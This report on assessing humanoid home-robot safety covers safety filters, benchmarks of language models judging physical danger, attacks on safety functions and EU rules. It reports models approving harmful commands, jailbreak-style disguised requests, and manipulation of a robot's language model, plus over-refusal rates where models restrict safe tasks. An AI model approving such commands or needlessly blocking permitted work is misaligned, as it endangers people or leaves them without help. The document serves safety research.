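The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires. To follow the falling speed limit, the robot has to brake at α × v. At 1.4 m/s that is 2.8 m/s², but the home robot can manage only 2.0 m/s². Capping its speed at 1.0 m/s reduces the required braking to 2.0 m/s². When it carries tea at 0.3 m/s and brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s², α has to come down to about 1.6 per second.

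If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, it can travel 20 cm at top speed before a new limit takes effect. The engineer can subtract those 20 cm from every distance reading, so that a measured 0.7 m counts as 0.5 m and the robot stops approaching.

If a visitor walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks even while the robot stands still. Once the visitor is closer than 1.3 m, the robot would have to back away to satisfy the rule. At 0.7 m it would have to retreat at 1.2 m/s, which is faster than its top speed. The robot therefore still needs the protective distance as well as the filter.

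To steady the woman, the robot needs a second mode that allows contact and limits force. If the learned model decides when to switch modes, a wrong decision can remove the distance limit. It might be safer for the woman to switch modes by pressing a button on the arm, or for the robot to switch only after it has stopped beside her.

*Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, finds that traditional safe control has enabled provable guarantees in structured settings. It identifies two persistent difficulties outside those settings: goals and physical behaviour that change over time, and robots with so many joints that the calculations become hard. Both difficulties apply to a humanoid robot in a living room.

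### People the sensors miss, and hazards of meaning

The filter uses d, the distance to the nearest person the sensors have detected. If a toddler is hidden behind the sofa, d is the distance to somebody else or has no value. The filter then allows full speed because its arithmetic, though correct, doesn't account for the toddler.

Poor images can also greatly affect learned models. In tests by the group Robocurve, robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold 27% of the time, according to *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%. The report doesn't define the threshold, so the increase is more informative than either number. The increase is also a reason why a filter should not depend on the same camera as the model.

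Other hazards depend on the context of an action. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania explains in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The two movements can have the same speed, force and distance from the person's body, so a filter that limits only those quantities would allow both.

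Context can also make a harmless action dangerous. *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe* (Bovitz, 2026) describes a system called IMPACT, which assesses which objects a robot may touch. It treats a plastic bottle as safe to push when it stands alone but unsafe next to a glass one. A standard robot might not reach into a crowded fridge at all.

Sometimes a robot should deal with a hazard and carry on with the task rather than refuse it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) uses the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a dusty plate. It should wipe the plate first. Likewise, if the woman is already halfway out of her chair and a home robot refuses to help because it is holding tea, she is left without support. The robot has to put the cup down and then take her arm.

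A learned model can identify such hazards, and a filter can then restrict the robot's movements to avoid them. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to work out rules from what the robot sees, such as where it may go in a crowded hallway. A filter based on control barrier functions then keeps the robot within those rules. For the home robot, the model could mark the space above a person's hand as off limits to the kettle. The filter would reliably enforce that boundary, but only if the model had recognised the hand.

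### How well models recognise danger

Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues at King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon tested language models as robot controllers in everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. They based the harmful tasks on research and FBI reports on abuse involving technology, and stated some instructions openly and implied others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) also tested whether the models treated people differently, for example in how close a robot should stand or whom it should rescue.

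When a journal published the work in November 2025, Lindahl (2025) reported that every model had failed. Each approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, from its user. Several identified no obstacle to a robot frightening office staff with a kitchen knife. One proposed that a robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

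The mobility aid is the most relevant case for the home robot, which could tidy away the woman's stick gently, slowly and without touching her. She might then fall, and no contact limit would prevent that. However, the researchers assessed the models' written outputs, and the paper first appeared in June 2024. Current models are much more capable, so the study is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how they would score.

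Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks cover similar ground. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based on American hospital injury reports and the kinds of limits that apply to robots. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated images with a constraint attached. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth.

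The leading models of September 2025 identified the type of injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging what an action would do, with the top models scoring 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury were off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 m.

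The models did worst at following limits specific to a robot's body. For example, an instruction might state that the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm and ask the model to point to objects the robot could safely pick up. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the stated limit.

Newer models are better at much of this, though the tests have also become harder. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images. The model has to choose a type of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, adding precautions or calling a person. It also has to identify the hazard and propose a workable next action. An answer counts as a complete safe decision only if every part that applies is right.

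| Model | Complete safe decisions, single image | Complete safe decisions, sequence | Went ahead when it shouldn't have, sequence | Held back needlessly, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |
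| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the test, rarely went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called someone. It was much more likely to restrict a task that was safe. On single images, it identified the hazard and chose the right type of response in 69.6% of cases, but it also proposed an adequate way for the robot to handle the hazard in only 56.1%.

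RoboBrain2.0-7B, a much smaller model designed for robots, usually went ahead regardless. This is worrying because a robot that can't wait for a cloud server needs a model small enough to run on board.

Some of the errors may be disagreements about the right answer. When three more experts labelled a sample of the tasks, their majority answer matched the official response type in 94.0% of the single-image cases and 91.7% of the sequences. However, an answer passes if it includes at least half of the required precautions, so a robot that put a lid on the tea but ignored the child in its path could pass.

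Even a perfect score would not establish a performance level. With no errors in 1,632 tasks, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate on similar tasks is below about one in 540. If the home robot faced one such decision in each of its 2,000 active hours a year, it could still make three or four wrong ones. This is not a forecast, because ordinary hours are mostly easier than these tests, but it shows that a perfect benchmark score falls far short of demonstrating a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

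A benchmark also tests only the model, not the whole robot. Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to measure whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026) argues that passing this test is necessary but does not certify the system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a model could pass and then run on a robot whose hand closes faster than the model predicts.

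### Explicit rules, repeated checks and safety data

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026) argues that robots need protection that takes account of context. According to GRASP Lab, the paper proposes three defences that should work together: clearer rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training data about which actions are safe.

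Developers can include a list of rules, often called a constitution, in the instructions a model receives before every task. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes constitutions generated automatically from images and injury reports. The best result on the first ASIMOV benchmark was an alignment rate of 84.3%, so almost one case in six was not aligned. The difficulty is often in applying a rule. For example, a model told not to lift more than 20 kg still has to estimate a box's weight from a picture.

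Safety checks at several stages are meant to catch failures that a single safeguard would miss. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which works out safety requirements for the current situation and then produces a plan that satisfies them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* recommends separate layers for monitoring the robot and for intervening. It argues that checking a robot before use is not enough when its tasks and surroundings keep changing.

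Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous commands will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent. If both depend on the same blurred image, they may miss nearly the same 10%. The number of layers can also be misleading because sometimes only one layer can catch a particular danger. Suppose the home robot has a check on each instruction, a check on the plan, a distance filter and a force limit. Only the check on the plan might stop the robot from lifting the woman while it holds her tea, because each request is acceptable by itself and the movement may break no distance or force limit.

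A small amount of safety data can have a large effect. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 images with constraints and worked examples of how to apply them. After training, the model broke fewer constraints than any of the major models they compared it with, and its written reasoning became about half as long.

Training on Cui and colleagues' 40,000 examples doubled Qwen3.5-4B's score on sequences and stopped it from going ahead when it should have held back, as the table above shows. But the trained model also restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks and was more likely to call a person when it could have recovered by itself. If the robot in the woman's home called her son every time it dropped a spoon, someone would soon switch it off.

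### Completing a task and doing it safely

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid had achieved a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. The result is impressive for a humanoid on a working line, but the 96% figure measures how often the robot completed the job and doesn't count dangerous movements.

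Some of the failures may have been harmless, such as a bracket that slipped back into its bin. A success can be dangerous if the robot swings its arm past someone's face on the way to the tray. The home robot would be counted as successful if it delivered the tea by passing it over a grandchild's head, but not if it stopped with the cup safely on a table.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures this difference in simulation by checking whether a robot uses too much force, disturbs nearby objects, destabilises what it is holding or hits itself. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe by these criteria. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. These aren't injury rates, because knocking over a nearby box counts as a violation even when nobody would be hurt.

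*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that four models completed tasks unsafely in 6% to 12% of attempts and failed unsafely in another 15% to 37%. Better models tended to have fewer unsafe successes, so improving a robot's skill seems to help. The weakest model fell furthest behind on tasks involving heat or energy, which would include carrying tea.

Success rates also depend heavily on the task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 32% at using a dustpan. The factory robot had a narrow job and several weeks of extra training. A home robot needs to do many things, but Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, acknowledged to Ars Technica, as cited by UA.News, that developers must choose between that range and maximum accuracy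 in specific situations.

DeepMind tested safety separately. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 checks its own reasoning while it moves, which raised safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. A 33% gain could mean a rise from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%, so an assessor would need the underlying rates. On ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which disguises dangerous requests, the supervising model scored 99.5%, up from 82% for the July model, according to Infobae. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%, which is also a big improvement in under four months.

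### Can a learned component be the safeguard?

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, to control equipment that conventional safety functions guard, and to help develop a safety function. The distance filter is an example of the second use, and most of the disagreement is about the first.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second class requires additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small network that only detects people might fit the second class, while a general vision-language model looks closer to the third.

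TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, can set them because it is a technical specification. The EU also has separate approval rules for safety components whose behaviour evolves.

Google DeepMind's publications contain both sides of the dispute. Parada writes that the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and describes this as a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Hansen and Xu report that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But in the model card published the same day, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

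The model card is a better guide for an assessor than a successful demonstration. The standards require a robot to stop and require evidence of how reliably it will do so, but a demonstration shows only that it can stop. On a related skill, finding the exact moment of an event in a video, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk about 1.5 m.

Excluding learned components altogether would have a drawback, though. A laser scanner can detect that something is in the way, but it can't distinguish a hand from a mug or a baby from a doll. Hazards that depend on what an object is may have no conventional safeguard, so even an unreliable learned safeguard could prevent some injuries.

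A reasonable compromise is to let the learned model slow or stop the robot, but not let it raise a speed limit, shorten a separation distance or cancel a stop that the conventional sensors have triggered. The manufacturer then leaves the model out when calculating the performance level. The model could trigger a stop by mistake while the woman is leaning on the arm, so any stop it triggers must also leave the arm in place to support her.

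Only a learned component can recognise the remaining hazards, but they are too serious to leave to it. For these, the manufacturer should change the task. The home robot could use a fixed hot-water dispenser instead of a kettle. The dispenser would pour only when a mug is locked under the spout, and the robot would lift the mug out once its lid is closed. The robot's software would then not have to tell a mug from a hand.

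## Protecting the safety functions from attack

The home robot's stop depends on a distance sensor, a few stored settings and some software. Someone who alters one of these can disable the stop without breaking any part, and the earlier test results will still look good. The assessor therefore has to review the hazard list again and ask how somebody could interfere with each protective measure.

### Adding attacks to the hazard list

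CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, has nearly finished EN 50742, a standard for protecting safety functions from attack. The public draft, *Protection against corruption* (2025), covers accidental and deliberate changes to hardware, software or data that could make a machine dangerous. The final draft had gone to a vote by October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions.

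The draft builds on the ISO 12100 risk assessment and adds three principles. Vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that an attacker can use, cannot create new hazards. Nobody can predict how likely an attacker is to exploit one. An assessor can therefore judge the risk only by the vulnerability's effect on functional safety.

The first principle saves a lot of work, because the hazard list already includes the moving arm, the hot tea and the robot's 80 kg. But it holds only if the list covers everything the robot can physically do. An assessor might leave out the robot walking into the bedroom at night and leaning on the sleeping woman, since no task or likely fault would cause it, but an intruder could order the robot to do it. The list therefore has to start from the strength and reach of the motors, before considering what the software normally permits.

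IBF Solutions describes the draft's method as comparing attackers' abilities with the effort an attack would take. This is consistent with the second principle if the rating covers how hard an attack would be, not whether anyone will try. The assessor sets a safety-related security level from 0 to 3 based on how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be, how much time they would have and how severe the injury would be. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, so it doesn't apply to a home robot with a permanent internet connection.

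For each safety function, the assessor can ask:

- What could alter or disable it?
- How could someone reach that part?
- What would happen to the person nearby?
- How many robots could one attack affect?
- Which defence would prevent the attack or limit the injury?

Some interference belongs in the ordinary hazard list. The IEC specification *Security aspects related to functional safety* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) concentrates on malicious attacks and leaves out rewired hardware and physical bypasses. The safety engineer has to foresee, for example, that the woman's nephew might tape over a sensor because the robot keeps stopping.

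### Tracing attacks on the stop that detects people

In the home robot, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, the safety software compares it with the protective distance, and the motor controllers stop the robot. An attack could prevent a necessary stop, so that the robot walks into the woman, or trigger an unnecessary one while she is leaning on its arm.

An attack could also delay the stop, even if every distance reading is genuine. The protective distance was 1.90 m for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s and a visitor walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the readings arrive half a second late, the visitor covers another 0.8 m and the robot another 0.5 m, so the protective distance would have to be 3.20 m. A robot that still used 1.90 m could hit the visitor.

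The table follows the routes to this one function.

| Route | What someone could change | Worst result | Robots affected at once | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The scanner misses a person or detects one who isn't there | Collision, or a fall after a needless stop | One | A second sensor of a different kind; slow down when they disagree |
| Home network | Distance readings or stop commands are false or late | Collision or fall | One | Wire the scanner directly to the safety controller; treat a late reading as a missing one |
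| Cloud console | A stolen staff password allows a shorter protective distance | Collisions | All 10,000 | The robot rejects any setting looser than its built-in limit; two employees approve each fleet-wide command |
| Update channel | Altered software replaces the stop function | Collisions and falls | All 10,000 | The robot checks the manufacturer's digital signature; the safety software stays out of routine updates |
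| Service port | A visitor changes the settings by hand | Collision or fall | One | A locked port, a seal and a record of every change |

The worst injury is much the same in every row, perhaps a broken hip, so the number of robots affected largely determines which attack routes deserve the most work. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues similarly in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that attackers rarely get in through the robot itself, because the passwords, consoles and update channels around it are easier to attack and give access to many devices. ESET sells protection for such systems, but his reasoning is sound.

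The draft standard covers a machine's interfaces to external services but not the services themselves, so the manufacturer's cloud console is out of scope, although it can reach every robot. One of the defences in the third row is therefore in the robot, which should reject dangerous settings even from the manufacturer.

An attacker may also be able to manipulate the robot's language model. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction can lead to a dangerous movement even when its wording isn't openly harmful. The stop therefore has to work whatever commands the model outputs.

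### Why an attack is not a random failure

Engineers can estimate how often components fail. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes a figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for safety functions, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member from the chip company Analog Devices. At that rate, 10,000 home robots, each active for 2,000 hours a year, would together have about nine dangerous failures a year.

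Those nine failures would happen in different homes on different days. Even with the whole fleet active, the chance of ten or more independent failures in the same hour would be about one in 10³⁰. An attacker with access to the update channel could disable the same function in all 10,000 robots within an hour.

The attacker can also choose when a motor fails. The woman leans on the robot for about ten minutes a day, which is 3% of its active time, so a random motor failure has a 3% chance of happening while she is leaning on it. Someone watching through the robot's camera could wait until she leans on it and then cause the same failure, which makes that chance about 33 times as high.

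Duplicating parts also protects less against attacks than against random faults. Two sensors with independent faults rarely fail at the same time, but if both take their settings from the same console, an attacker can defeat both with one stolen password. Safety engineers already allow for shared causes of failure, such as a power surge that destroys both channels, but an attacker will deliberately look for one.

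A good operating record is also weaker evidence of security than of component reliability. Ten million hours without a component failure suggest that the next million will probably go well, but the same period without an attack may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. The risk can change on the day someone publishes it.

An invented figure such as "0.01 attacks a year" would therefore be misleading in the assessment. It is more useful to assume that an attack succeeds, then work out the worst injury it could cause and how many robots it could reach. Attacks that are easy and could hurt many people get priority. A manufacturer may then spend money defending against an attack that never happens, but a low average over many years is not a good reason to ignore a weakness that exposes 10,000 people at once.

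### What has already happened

In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down before a dangerous condition could cause an explosion or a gas release. Some of them detected a problem and shut down part of the plant, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, but the intruders had been working towards control of the workers' last automatic protection. The case is the best evidence that some attackers deliberately target safety functions.

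The evidence on humanoids comes from researchers who looked for flaws. *SoK* (2025) assessed three humanoids against 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. It found that developers concentrated on protecting applications and left the more basic layers underneath dangerously exposed. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker take full control of several models from the Chinese company Unitree, including two humanoids. An attack using the flaw could spread from one robot to another.

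Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two more flaws in August 2026, both in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Either could give an outsider full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme showed that an attack could pass from one robot to another, but he tested only two, in one room. Unitree had corrected its cloud service in July, so the attack no longer worked as he had demonstrated it. On 1 September, Unitree released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme hasn't checked this.

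The same article describes flaws in a four-legged robot, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, that let outsiders steer it, trigger its emergency stop or lock out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no solution for these flaws. A weakness in Shark robot vacuums let one owner's device command other people's until the manufacturer fixed it in July 2026. The same weakness in a home humanoid could lead to injuries, which are unlikely with a vacuum cleaner.

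The Robotic Hacking Community, which runs a public database of flaws that launched on 2 December 2026, judged that 81 of 255 robot flaws could have serious physical effects. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, or about half, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. Because they cover only known flaws, these figures do not measure the share of robots that are vulnerable or the rate of attacks. They suggest, however, that an assessor should ask how quickly a manufacturer has repaired its earlier products.

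### A safety controller that the network cannot rewrite

The main defence is to keep the safety functions on a separate, simple computer. In the home robot, this safety controller would have its own wires to the laser scanner, the force sensors and the brakes. It would store the protective distance and the force limits in memory that no network message can change. The main computer, which runs the learned model and connects to the internet, could request a lower speed but never a higher one.

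Janosik recommends the same division, with emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits governed by fixed rules. The AI can decide how to do a task, he told Computer Weekly, "but it should never decide whether fundamental safety rules apply". With this division, an intruder who takes over the main computer can do no more than a badly mistaken model could.

Putting safety functions on a separate controller doesn't protect them if a message from outside can change the controller's rules. The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were separate, but engineers could reprogram them over a network, and so could the intruders.

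Even a controller that nobody can rewrite can enforce limits only on what it measures, so an intruder could still have the robot hide the woman's walking stick or pour hot water near her hand. The main computer also has to be unable to switch the robot into the mode for steadying her, which is another reason to use a button on the arm.

Two-legged robots are harder to protect, because the balance software they need for a safe stop usually runs on a computer outside the safety controller. The 2026 flaws in the G1 EDU gave access to this kind of computer. An attacker who controlled it could make it ignore a stop command from the safety controller, and cutting the power would make the robot fall. A wheeled base avoids this problem because the safety controller can apply the brakes directly.

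Software that nobody can rewrite remotely is hard to repair. If the safety controller has a flaw, technicians have to visit 10,000 homes. At eight visits a day each, 50 technicians would need 25 working days. A compromise is to accept a signed update only while the robot is parked and someone in the house holds down a button. An intruder could still trick some owners into pressing it, but couldn't rewrite the software on the whole fleet overnight.

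### When a security measure creates a hazard

Safety and security conflict most clearly over urgent repairs. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers because of flaws that could let someone nearby change their pacing or drain their batteries. The fix was a software update at a clinic. The agency knew of no patients harmed by such an attack, but experience with earlier updates suggested a 0.003% chance that the device would stop working completely. That would be about 14 pacemakers if all 465,000 were updated. The agency advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors, which made sense because the update's risk was small and known, while nobody could estimate the risk of an attack.

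The home robot's manufacturer could face a similar choice. Suppose a security engineer finishes a patch, but retesting the robot's stop function takes three weeks. Releasing the patch immediately could introduce a fault into a safety function, but waiting would leave every home exposed to attack. During the retesting, the manufacturer could switch off the vulnerable connection and make the robot move more slowly. If the woman relies on a function that needs the connection, the manufacturer would have to warn her first.

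A separate safety controller greatly reduces this conflict. If the patch changes only the networking software, engineers need to check that the safety controller still behaves correctly when that software fails, but they don't have to repeat every test of the stop. A patch to the safety controller itself still needs the full tests.

Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad one. If 100 robots in a fleet of 10,000 receive an update a day before the rest, a fault or a malicious change may show up before it reaches the others. The delay also means that most of the fleet waits an extra day for any repair the update contains. An attacker who controls the release system could skip the stages, unless the robots enforce the delay.

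Access locks can also conflict with rescue. Suppose the robot has fallen across the woman's legs, or its arm has locked around her after a fault. A neighbour or paramedic needs to free her immediately and won't have a password. The robot should have a mechanical release that anyone can find and use, and that lets the arm give way slowly so it doesn't drop her.

A malicious visitor could also use the release that frees a person from a robot's arms. This is an acceptable risk, because someone in the room could push the person over anyway, and the release affects only one robot. A remote command that releases the arms of 10,000 robots shouldn't exist. In general, changing a safety limit should require strong proof of identity, but anyone should be able to free a person without it.

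The third conflict arises when the robot detects a possible attack. According to IBF Solutions, a machine must go into a safe state when it detects tampering with its safety data. For a factory arm, that usually means stopping. But if the home robot responded by going limp while the woman was leaning on it, it could injure her.

False alarms could make this a frequent problem. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per robot every 1,000 active hours. The fleet would have 20,000 false alarms a year, about 600 of them while someone was leaning on a robot. If the response were to cut the power, these alarms could cause up to 600 falls a year. An attacker might also set off the alarm on purpose.

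The safer response depends on what the robot is doing. It should disconnect from the network and refuse new tasks, but keep holding the woman until she is sitting or standing securely. If it is holding a cup of tea, it should put it down. It should park and call for help only after that. This works only if the safety controller can hold the arm steady without relying on the main computer, so the manufacturer has to design the response along with the brakes.

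### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Webinar*, an announcement by the Swedish research institute RISE. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. They must identify the software and data that compliance with the safety requirements depends on and protect them against accidental and intentional changes. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and be able to show which safety software is installed.

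Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must, where the circumstances and risks call for it, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". After the findings of 2025 and 2026, a manufacturer could hardly argue that a takeover of a humanoid was unforeseeable. The section also requires a log of interventions and new safety software versions, covering the five years after each upload. If a home robot hurt someone, an investigator could use the log to check whether it was running the software that the assessor had examined.

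Under the regulation, an emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Losing power or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation or make the machine drop anything it is holding. A two-legged robot that collapses when its power fails would have trouble meeting this requirement. A change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so a planned security patch shouldn't normally count as one. The manufacturer must still show that the patched robot is safe.

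The IEC 62443 series contains the main security standards for industrial control systems. They cover how a company develops its products and what the whole system and each component must do. Under the draft of EN 50742, manufacturers can use them as an alternative to the draft's own method. Their security levels run from 1 to 4 according to the kind of attacker a product should resist. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means and few resources, while level 4 covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. A manufacturer can't convert a security level into a performance level, because a performance level is a rate of failure.

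ISO 10218:2025 connects these standards to robots. According to the committee member writing in ELE Times, it now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to IEC TS 63074, which relies on IEC 62443. He would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443, but whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity at all remains controversial. More detailed guidance, ISO 20218-3, was still in preparation when he wrote. Here too, the home robot's manufacturer can only borrow from ISO 10218.

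Some manufacturers already have their robots certified. Techman Robot (2026) announced in October that one of its lines of collaborative arms had been certified to IEC 62443-4-2 at level 2, after an assessment by the testing company DEKRA. An independent assessment is better evidence than a manufacturer's assurances. But IEC 62443-4-2 covers components, so the certificate doesn't establish that a factory's whole network is secure, or that the arm is safe to touch. Level 2 is also meant for attackers much less capable than the kind who reached the Saudi plant.

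The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more generally, including many that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. It requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks to limit the effects of incidents, including effects on users' health and safety. Manufacturers therefore have a legal duty to address physical danger to people in their security work, but only where the danger comes through a security problem.

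Under the act, manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must supply these updates separately from new features. This suits a home robot, because an urgent repair can then be installed without changing the learned model. Users must be able to postpone an automatic update, and the robot should never install one while it is holding somebody.

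Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that products placed on the market before then come under it only if somebody substantially modifies them. A home robot sold in spring 2027 might stay outside the update rules for its whole life, so a careful buyer would ask for the same commitments in the contract.

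The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to older products. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines. If the home robot's manufacturer becomes aware of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

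All reports go through one EU website, which opened on the day the reporting duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that companies have to fill in a form for each event because the site's first version doesn't connect automatically to their systems. A manufacturer should register and decide who sends the report before anything happens, since 24 hours is little time for people who are also trying to make 10,000 robots safe.

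According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, EU rules treat an attacker's takeover of the security update channel as a severe incident even if nobody has been hurt yet. But manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that nobody has maliciously exploited, however dangerous it could be. If a researcher showed that every home robot of one model can be made to fall, the rules wouldn't require the manufacturer to tell the authorities. The EU plans to accept voluntary reports of such flaws, and of near misses, in a later version of its reporting website.

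## Assessing harm to the mind

Limits on contact force work because the robot controls how hard it presses, and volunteers can report when the pressure starts to hurt. Harm to the mind is rarely as easy to measure. Fear shows within seconds, but loneliness can take months to develop, and the robot may be only one of its causes.

Four effects need separate assessment, because they develop at different speeds and call for different remedies. The woman with the home robot may feel acute fear or strain, and tense up when it walks towards her chair. She may misplace her trust, and put her weight on its arm before it is ready because it has never let her fall. She may become attached to the robot and dependent on it, and come to prefer its company to that of her friends. The manufacturer may deliberately manipulate her by designing the robot's conversation to stop her from cancelling her subscription.

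### Fear and strain near a moving robot

Stress makes people sweat, which raises the skin's electrical conductance within seconds. It also tends to raise the heart rate and make the heartbeat more regular. Researchers often combine these signals with questionnaires such as *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), which asks people how nervous they felt near a robot, how likely it was to cause pain and how threatening it was.

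A robot's speed has a fairly consistent effect on people. In *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues, 2022), 42 people assembled a machine part with a robot arm. The researchers varied the speed of the arm's joints from 30 to 270 degrees per second and set its closest distance to the person's chest at either 30 or 40 cm. In some trials the person pressed a button when ready for the next step, and in others the robot continued after 25 seconds. Speed and control over the timing affected people's experience and physical reactions most. Distance may have mattered less only because the two settings were just 10 cm apart.

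Larger differences in distance do seem to matter. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies of collaborative robots. In one, people showed more stress when the robot worked 1 m away than at 1.5 or 2 m. In another, set in virtual reality, people felt less stress and frustration when the robot arm used text, lights and gestures to guide them. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that people felt safer around a robot when they saw it as calm and predictable.

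Mobile robots can cause stress in people they aren't interacting with. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) seated 17 people in an apartment while one or two robot dogs moved around them. Skin and heart signals indicated more stress with two robots than with one, and more with either than during a relaxing nature film. The film is a weak comparison, because other noisy moving machines, such as a vacuum cleaner, might also have caused more stress than the film did.

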